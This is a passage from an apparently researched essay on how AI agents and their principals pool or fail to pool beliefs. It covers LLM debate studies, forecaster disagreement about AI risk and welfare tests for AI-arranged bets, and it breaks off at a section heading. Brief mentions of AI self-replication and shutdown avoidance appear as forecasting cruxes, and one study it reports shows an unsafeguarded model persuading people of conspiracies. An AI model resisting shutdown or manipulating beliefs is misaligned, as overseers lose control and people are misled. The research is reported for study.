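The loss in accuracy is smaller than one might expect from that figure, because in those cases the better action is right 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. Over all cases, agents that exchange actions choose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for agents that exchange probabilities. Exchanging probabilities also works only because the first coin matters by itself. If it didn't, Alice would start by announcing 50% however the coin landed, and the agents would face the two-coin problem again.

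Shi and colleagues then tested four language models: GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4. Two copies of a model had to find a way through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each copy had a map with half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies took turns sending messages about the next move, and succeeded only if they got every move right. The tests used 30 mazes, with ten attempts at each.

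Asking the models to state probabilities hardly helped. For three of the four, success was similar to or lower than with actions alone, and GPT-4.1-mini improved only slightly. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. The program replaced each agent's forecast with how often each move had been right in cases with the same combination of current and previous forecasts. After four rounds of messages, every model succeeded at least twice as often with the corrected probabilities as with the uncorrected ones.

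Some of that gain came from the layout of the mazes rather than from pooling evidence. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with an even split between down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, which suggests that the forecasts were conveying some private information.

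When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full answers instead of a few numbers, success fell to nearly zero, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. So an agent may fail to pool evidence even when the other is free to describe what it sees. These were mostly small models, and stronger ones may use long messages better. Still, a transcript of two agents explaining themselves at length is not good evidence that either has used what the other knows.

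### Debate among copies of one model

Developers often have several copies of a language model debate a question in the hope of getting a better answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from having several answers to choose from. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense, among other subjects. The copies then read each other's answers and revised their own over two, three or five rounds. Choi and colleagues tried three ways of connecting them, which made nine kinds of debate, and took a majority vote at the end. They compared this with a majority vote on the first answers. Average accuracy was as follows:

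| Model | One copy | Best of the nine kinds of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did slightly better than voting on a few benchmarks, but it could also make accuracy much worse. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, and a vote among copies that hadn't debated was right 99% of the time. Copies that read all of each other's answers for three rounds were right only 67% of the time.

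Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears five answers and adds a matching ball for each. If the other agents are also right 60% of the time, it adds, on average, three right balls and two wrong ones, which makes nine right balls out of 15, or 60% again. A single debate may raise or lower the agent's belief in the right answer, but on average that belief does not change. The theorem requires that the agents it listens to have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it does.

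That condition describes agents who have nothing to learn from each other. If Alice and Bob showed each other their coins, their belief in the right answer would rise from 50% to 100% every time. The copies in these tests had all read the same question, so they had no private evidence to pool. In the urn model, agents also take account of each other's answers but not the reasons for them. The results are therefore a reason for caution about debate between identical agents, but they don't settle whether two agents with different companies' files would gain from talking. In a test closer to that situation, Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. The best debate on medical questions then scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting, but voting still did better on school mathematics.

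Debate works better if right answers are harder to abandon than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues prevented copies of Qwen from changing a correct answer, average accuracy rose to more than 82%, but doing this requires knowing the answer in advance. A practical substitute, having copies keep any answer that matched the majority, raised accuracy in two-round debates from about 73% to 76%, which is still no better than voting at the start.

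### Hidden anchors and delayed agreement

Agents can also converge on a belief that none of them stated at the start. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. Each copy stated probabilities, read one neighbour's answer and revised its own, for five rounds. They tested three models on ten cases, three times each, for a total of 90 conversations.

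In simple theories of opinion, people move towards the average of those around them, so nobody ends up outside the range of the group's first opinions. The models often ended up outside that range. In one conversation about a case of COVID, confidence in the right diagnosis rose from 60% to 93%. In 77% of conversations with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's confidence in the right diagnosis rose more than ten points above the group's highest starting figure. This happened in about a quarter of conversations for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

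Leaving the starting range isn't suspicious in itself. The companies with the alarms moved from 80% to 94%, and they were right to, because each had learned about a second alarm. But the copies of Llama had all read the same symptoms. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each copy has a hidden *anchor*, an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated one whatever its neighbour says:

change in belief = α × (neighbour's belief − own belief) + β × (anchor − own belief)

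They estimated the anchors from some conversations and used them to predict others. For Llama, the anchors explained 44% of the variation in how beliefs changed, compared with about 5% for the simpler theories. For Qwen, the anchors did no better than the simpler theories on average, and for gpt-oss they did much worse.

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and one task, and that they inferred the anchors from the models' answers without looking inside the models. An anchor can also be wrong: Llama moved the most but ended on the right diagnosis only 43% of the time, compared with 57% for the others. If both companies send agents built on the same model, those agents might agree on something the model already tended to produce rather than on what the companies' evidence supports.

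In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personalities and had them discuss a choice with no right answer, such as whether a manager should put a business goal ahead of avoiding harm. Each conversation lasted ten rounds, and the study covered three open-weight models and five sets of choices. They trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether its stated choice matched its partner's.

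When a copy switched to its partner's side, its internal activity still differed from that of copies that had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three turns but didn't vanish. The copies also hedged more after a switch. The classifier only finds a pattern that goes along with stated agreement, so this doesn't prove that they secretly kept their old view. The pattern was clear only across many conversations. Within a single conversation, the internal measure changed direction on more than half of the turns, so a designer couldn't use it to check whether two particular agents had really come to agree. It would be easier to let the agents keep talking for a few rounds after they first agree, and then ask them again.

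## Why informed people keep disagreeing

Suppose the two companies talk for months, read the same reports and still say 70% and 20%. If these figures are common knowledge, at least one of the other premises of Aumann's theorem must be false, but the theorem doesn't show which. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for disagreements like this, and each predicts something different:

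| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Unshared information | The gap closes once the parties show each other their evidence |
| Different priors or models | The gap survives full disclosure, and the parties draw different conclusions from the same event |
| Discounting what others know | People move less for evidence that someone else found than for the same evidence when they found it themselves |
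| Motives to hold or state a view | Estimates depend on who is listening and what the speaker stands to gain |
| Confusion over words | The gap shrinks once the parties define the question precisely |

Researchers can't tell the five explanations apart from the size of a gap alone. They have to control what people know, or observe how the gap changes when the question or the audience changes.

### Laboratory groups that share a prior

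In a laboratory, experimenters can tell everyone the odds at the start, which largely rules out different priors. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page did this in *Public and Private Information* (1990), using a procedure much like the standard protocol. Each participant received private evidence about an unknown state and acted on it. Everyone then saw a public summary of the group's actions and acted again, over several rounds. Perfect Bayesians would eventually have pooled all their information. The participants roughly followed the theory, but they drew fewer inferences than they could have and pooled only part of their information.

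*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), by Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri, helps explain why informed people keep disagreeing. They tested 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. Each person saw a private clue about which of two states was true and guessed, then repeatedly saw their neighbours' latest guesses and guessed again. A Bayesian would work out what the neighbours must have seen, as Carly did with Bob's repeated 1/3. The researchers estimated that only 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned this way, and that the rest used the simpler method of following the majority. They can count the same clue several times if it reaches them through several neighbours.

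In both experiments, participants had to infer other people's evidence from their behaviour, so failures of inference could explain the results. Conlon, Mani and colleagues removed this difficulty in *Not Learning from Others* (2022). Their participants guessed the mix of colours in an urn after they and a teammate had each drawn some balls from it. Their guesses responded much less to the teammate's draws than to their own, whether they had to ask the teammate about the draws, heard the exact results from the experimenter, or even watched the teammate draw. Conlon and colleagues ruled out distrust, confusion and poor memory as causes. In a related study of married couples in Chennai, husbands' beliefs responded less than half as much to their wives' findings as to their own. Wives gave both equal weight, but women also discounted evidence from strangers.

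Discounting each other's evidence is enough to keep parties far apart, even when they share a prior and have shown each other everything. Take the two companies whose independent alarms are each right 80% of the time. If only the first company's alarm goes off, the evidence cancels out and both companies should say 50%. But if each counts the other's alarm at half strength, the first company multiplies its odds of 4 to 1 by the square root of 1/4, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%. The second company likewise ends at 33%. More disclosure can't close this gap, because neither company has anything left to disclose.

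### Professional forecasters at long range

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't give people a common prior, but they can compare questions on which private information is more or less useful. Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann did this with economists' forecasts in *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?* (2010). A bank that knows its customers' recent spending may have an advantage in forecasting the economy over the next few months, but that knowledge helps much less with the year after next. So if private information were the main cause of disagreement, longer-range forecasts should be close together.

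Patton and Timmermann found that forecasters disagreed most in long-range forecasts, and that those who were more optimistic than their colleagues tended to stay that way. They concluded that different priors or models caused most of this disagreement. Forecasters also disagreed more in recessions, when they seemed to rely more on their prior beliefs.

This is stronger evidence against unshared information as the cause of disagreement than for different priors. Lasting disagreement could also arise because some forecasters publish unusual long-range forecasts to attract clients, since nobody can check them for two years. The pattern still matters for a long-running AI, because its principals have to agree on a mandate that depends on distant events, and access to each other's current files may do little to bring their forecasts of those events together.

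### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has run one of the most thorough attempts to resolve a disagreement by discussion, beginning with a tournament in 2022. Hadshar recounts that 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, generalists with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting competitions, took part. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, yet neither group materially changed the other's views.

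Some readers of the results thought the participants hadn't tried hard enough. They suspected that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that few of the experts could present them well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive project run in response in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

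The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", which the organisers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

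The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and asked each person to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups' estimates still didn't overlap, with the highest among the sceptics at 2% and the lowest in the concerned group at 2.4%.

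Even this small movement owed little to the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans appeared, which may have come from the discussion. The first reason illustrates Hanson's warning about new information that arrives while people talk. An observer who saw only the figures might have attributed the five-point fall to the sceptics' arguments.

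### What the participants had and hadn't understood

The evidence for each side was mostly public, so secret information can't explain much of the gap. The participants might still not have understood each other's arguments, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best on each side. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics thought it very hard to kill everyone, and that concerned participants thought it very hard to make AI systems pursue the right goals.

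A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries of the concerned side's arguments left out the first one on that side's own list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The two arguments start from opposite assumptions about what happens by default, so the omission may reflect the deepest part of the disagreement. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. But a better summary probably would not have closed the more than hundredfold gap between the groups' risk estimates.

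The project wasn't designed to measure discounting, but its figures suggest that it occurred. If the median sceptic had averaged the two groups' starting figures with a 1% weight on the concerned group's, the result would have been about 0.35%. The final median was 0.12%, which corresponds to a weight of less than 0.1%. By the same measure, the concerned median moved about a fifth of the way towards the sceptics' figure. Simple averaging exaggerates this contrast because it measures absolute change, and the sceptics' move from 0.10% to 0.12% is larger in relative terms. The sceptics had also come from the earlier tournament, so they may already have allowed for the views of worried experts before giving their first figures.

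Participants did respond to opinion, but mostly to their own side's. One of the questions most likely to change the sceptics' minds was whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried. For the concerned group, one was whether respected AI alignment researchers would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect peers whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good reasons. If so, each side treated its own experts' opinions as a summary of evidence, as Aaronson says everyone should, but gave much less weight to the other side's.

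### Which near-term questions mattered

The groups might have disagreed about AI risk because they expected different things to happen soon. To test this, the participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high the long-term risk would be if the answer were "yes". The organisers then calculated what each participant's risk estimate should be if the answer were "no".

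A good crux would work like this. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Their whole disagreement is then about growth, and in 2030 it will disappear. None of the real questions came close to this. The table gives the median answers for some of them:

| Question for 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes, if no |
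|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Will respected alignment researchers change their minds? | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Will superforecasters change their minds? | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Will major powers go to war? | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| Will technologies able to cause extinction advance? | 40%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
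| Will governments require tests before AI systems are deployed? | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Will US economic growth average more than 4%? | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

One of the best cruxes for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median forecast tenfold, because they gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would be slightly reassured if no such finding were made. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

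A large disagreement about the near future may not matter to a disagreement about long-term risk. The groups were 70 points apart on whether governments would require tests, but learning the answer would not have changed the typical member's view of the long-term risk in either group. The same was true of questions about short-term growth, whether AI risk would become more politicised, and whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by itself. Two principals could spend months settling questions like these without getting closer to agreement on the long-term risk, which determines what they want the AI to do.

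The conditional forecasts are the project's best evidence that the groups hold different models. If the groups had differed only about what would happen by 2030, their risk estimates would have converged once everyone assumed the same answer. Instead, the medians stay more than 20 points apart under most answers in the table. The two companies that read the same spike in failed logins in opposite ways also had different models.

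There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of events, and several surprises together might have moved people much further than one. Second, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't expect to move much without contradicting herself. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would end up above 1%, her estimate today would already have to be higher than 0.1%. The sceptics therefore expected small changes partly because they were already confident, and this doesn't by itself show that they were stubborn.

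In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried another way of finding cruxes, by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds. The interviews produced 75 questions.

### Timing, definitions and deeper assumptions

The wording of the question explains part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. When they asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low well-being or a halving of the population, the medians were close, at 30% and 40%, even though the groups' earlier estimates had differed by a factor of hundreds.

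Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group was about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Principals who disagree this much about dates might still agree on which dangers an AI should guard against, and differ mainly on how urgent those dangers are.

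People can also share a definition and still have different things in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if both sides learned that an AI had "resisted being shut down", a worried participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture something harmless that only technically met the definition. Critch described the same kind of confusion, which can persist even when the question is precise because people fill in the details from their own expectations.

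Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups' underlying assumptions also differed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Institute's summary suggested that this greater reliance on theory might result from the disagreement rather than cause it, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why the past is a poor guide.

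The project offers little direct evidence about motives. Another reader argued that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters also have reputations to protect, and no one varied the participants' incentives to see whether their answers changed.

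The participants were also few, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly, which probably excluded people who find the other side's arguments convincing. The results show that some informed people can argue for weeks and barely change their views, but not how common this is. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is progress that a single probability wouldn't capture.

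*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the arguments of prominent AI optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast. It finds that they differ mainly in their causal models, their forecasts and their concepts of intelligence and control, and less in their moral values. The evidence covers only what the speakers chose to say in public, but it supports the view that disagreements about AI are often about facts.

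### What later events did to the disagreement

By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. It happened in July of that year. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

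Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so this result does little to vindicate the more worried side. More importantly, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so someone who wanted to defer to the better forecasters could not have used these results to choose a side.

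Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same ordering over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about the pace of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. In one question, panellists estimate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers from mid-2025 and from April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap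 between them. Superforecasters now also expect some milestones slightly sooner than experts do.

The panel answers surveys and doesn't hold debates, so the most likely cause of this convergence is what everyone saw AI do in those nine months. That fits Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about people who watch the same events. Four months of argument in 2022 had produced much less convergence.

People who come to agree on the pace of AI may still disagree about extinction, the question that divided the 22 participants in 2023. Experts and superforecasters do now give similar figures for smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

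The median expert's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it advances slowly. Two experts with the same view of the danger could therefore give estimates that differ fivefold just because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. These experts were also far less worried than the concerned group of 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The earlier project deliberately recruited people with high estimates, so the gap it found does not represent the usual distance between experts and superforecasters.

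### Arguments from a machine

A machine might persuade people whom human opponents can't, because it can answer the particular evidence they find convincing, it doesn't lose patience, and conceding a point to it may be less embarrassing. Three outcomes of such a conversation are easy to confuse. People may change what they believe, they may change only the position they are willing to state, or a skilled speaker may move them toward a chosen view, whether or not that view is right.

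Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the idea on a hard case in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A control group that talked to the model about something else showed no comparable fall.

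Because the effect lasted, it looks more like a change of belief than a polite concession, although the researchers had to rely on what people reported. The effect also suggests that some of these beliefs had persisted because information had not been shared. If people held conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional needs, as psychologists had often assumed, facts should have made little difference. Even so, the average participant kept most of their belief after the conversation.

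People may resist an AI less because they see it as belonging to neither political side. A 2025 follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether the perceived source matters by varying whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs in both cases, so the arguments seem to matter more than who people think is making them.

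*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* seems at first to conflict with this. In its short online debates, people who thought they were facing an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent than people who thought they were facing a human. But these beliefs weren't randomly assigned. Participants reported them after the debate, and someone who had just given way might have preferred to think they had lost to a machine. The conspiracy experiment gives better evidence about cause and effect because it controlled what people were told about their opponent. The debate study also measured agreement immediately afterwards, which makes it harder to tell a change of belief from a change of stated position.

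The most serious criticism of these results is that AI can use the same persuasive skill to strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026), GPT-4o discussed conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model was about as effective at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

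If the first company's estimate dropped from 70% to 40% after talking to an AI, the change alone would not show that the company had learned anything. In Aumann's setting, parties revise their estimates because another party's honest estimate gives them information, but a persuasive AI can change an estimate just as much without providing any information.

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine". Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements predicted to win the group's support, the members rank and criticise them, and the system produces a revised version. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the trials. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the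 time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average.

These trials are evidence about stated positions more than about factual beliefs, because the questions were mostly about what policies to adopt and the system didn't check the facts in people's opinions. A statement can also win support by leaving out what the group disagrees about. Both companies could endorse the sentence "Stolen passwords are a serious threat to our networks" even if one put the chance at 70% and the other at 20%.

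## Designing an AI for parties whose beliefs are still moving

Two people can sign the same contract for opposite reasons, and if their beliefs are still changing, both may regret it. Critch told Filan that if his own work ever did harm, it would most likely be because somebody simply ran the formula, leaving people "unwittingly signed on to a protocol" that had looked good to each of them because of a false belief.

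### A deal that both parties come to reject

In the original cake example, Alice gives red a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%, and the robot bets on the difference. The example includes no reason for these probabilities. Suppose both started at 50% and each then received a private tip about the colour. Each tip has a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. Alice's tip was "red" and Bob's was "green".

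| | Probability of red | Value of the bet | Value of halving the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, before they compare notes | 90% | 27 | 20 |
| Bob, before they compare notes | 10% | 27 | 20 |
| Both, afterwards | 50% | 15 | 20 |

With only her own tip, Alice puts the odds of red at 9 to 1. Learning Bob's tip multiplies those odds by 1/9, which brings her back to even odds, and learning her tip brings Bob back to even odds too. Both would sign the bet before sharing their tips, but afterwards both would rather halve the cake. If the contract already binds them, each expects to get 5 less from the bet than from half the cake.

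Alice might see the problem without hearing Bob's tip. If she knows that they share a prior, she can infer his tip from his eagerness to bet on green. By the no-trade theorem, they would call off the bet once both had thought this through. But if the designer collects their beliefs privately and calculates the policy from those, neither sees how eager the other is to bet.

The loss grows if the robot divides cakes for years. Suppose Alice and Bob both think every later cake is equally likely to be red or green. The first cake makes the ratio of their weights 9 to 1 in favor of one of them, and no later cake changes it. That person gets every cake from then on because of an event that had a 50% chance given Alice and Bob's combined information.

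If the 90% and the 10% came from different priors, talking would change neither figure, and the bet would still be worth 27 to each. A designer who sees only the two figures can't tell which case this is. The bet beats halving for both only if each still gives their own colour more than a 2/3 chance after they have talked.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, that an option everyone prefers is better for society. Mongin (2015) objects in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that people can prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, which he calls *spurious unanimity*.

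Mongin's example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because it expects the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, which it would welcome. The other group treasures that way of life, and wants the bridge because it expects only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but at least one is wrong about what it will do. Mongin concludes that their unanimity gives an outside funder no reason to pay for it. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

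The cake bet fits this pattern. Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, but Alice expects red and Bob expects green. In Mongin's view, their agreement to bet doesn't show whether the bet is good or bad. He considers a narrower principle that counts a unanimous preference only if people also agree on which events are likelier and which outcomes are better. He shows that even this principle can fail, because people can agree on a probability that they would all abandon after talking to each other.

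His case uses an urn of black and white balls, of which, say, 10% are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private, put it back, and estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Both happen to draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives "even" a probability of 10%. But anybody who hears both figures can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

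An AI that collects sealed forecasts is in that listener's position. If it averages the two figures, it gets 10%, when the right answer is 100%. Mongin notes that this problem disappears in this example once Alice and Bob hear each other's figures and revise their own. He conjectures that other cases would need more rounds of revision, and that no fixed number of rounds would always be enough.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* observes that spurious unanimity also underlies a family of impossibility theorems. Mongin proved one in 1995, showing that if people's beliefs and tastes both differ, a Bayesian planner who respects every unanimous preference must fully adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Critch's machine avoids this only by evaluating each person's utility according to that person's own beliefs, which leads it to take bets.

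### Two tests for a bet

Forbidding every deal between people with different beliefs would rule out many useful ones. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give the example of a computer scientist with an idea for a company that will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested. She puts the chance of success at 90%. An investor who puts it at 30% supplies the money in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because both would still want it if they both believed 90%.

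Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a deal as an improvement only if it meets two conditions:

- everybody whom the deal affects prefers it, judging by their own beliefs
- there is some single probability distribution under which they would all still prefer it.

The cake bet fails the second condition because no shared probability of red, p, would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to halving. Alice prefers the bet only if 30p is more than 20, so p must be above 2/3, while Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − p) is more than 20, so p must be below 1/3.

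An AI could apply this test without knowing anybody's beliefs, because the second condition depends only on utilities. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every weighting of the parties, the deal gives a higher weighted average utility than the alternative in at least one state. With equal weights, the bet gives an average of 15 for either colour and halving gives 20, so the bet fails even if someone lies about the colour.

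Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) go further in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* and call some bets harmful. They start from a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Joe thought there was a 90% chance it was natural down, and Bob thought 10%. The two bet $100, although settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open and the winner would have to buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain $35, but together they were certain to lose $50.

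In the *belief-neutral* test, a planner who doesn't know whose belief is right tries each party's belief and every weighted average of them. One option is better than another if it gives a higher total utility under all of these beliefs. Halving the cake is better than the bet because it always gives a total of 40, while the bet always gives 30. A second version of the test avoids adding up people's utilities. A policy fails this version if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would help one person without hurting another. The bet fails this version too. For example, under Alice's original belief, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. If the robot instead gave her the whole cake with 70% probability and halved it otherwise, she would still expect 27, and Bob would expect 6.

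The two tests can disagree. If a whole cake were worth 40, twice as much as half, the bet would give the same total as halving. It would pass the belief-neutral test, because it wastes nothing and only moves cake from one person to the other. It would still fail the test of Gilboa and colleagues, since no shared belief would make both people expect to gain.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their test also has a loophole. Suppose the contract adds that if the cake is blue, the robot will bake a second one and give each person a whole cake. Neither Alice nor Bob thinks blue is possible, but if they both believed the cake was blue, they would both expect to gain from the contract. The whole contract, including the bet, therefore passes the test. The belief-neutral test doesn't have this problem, because it uses only beliefs in which blue has zero probability.

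The tests are also relevant to Critch's argument that bets make cooperation attractive. When Alice and Bob could each get 25 from a robot of their own, they agree to share one only with the bet. But separate robots would give them 50 in total, while the shared robot with the bet gives only 30. Judged by any single belief, sharing is therefore worse for them overall, unless separate robots cause harm not counted in the 25 each, such as feeding an arms race.

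The tests help parties whose beliefs are still moving by rejecting the cake bet before anybody has compared notes, but they don't pool any information. Applied to the two companies, they could stop the AI from shifting control based on the 70% and the 20%, but they wouldn't show whether it should guard passwords or software. Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge and that the planner is sure some of those beliefs are distorted. *Robust Social Planning* (2025), whose theory centres on errors in the individuals' models, addresses the remaining question of which belief a planner should act on if everybody's may be wrong.

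### Whether a designer may overrule the parties

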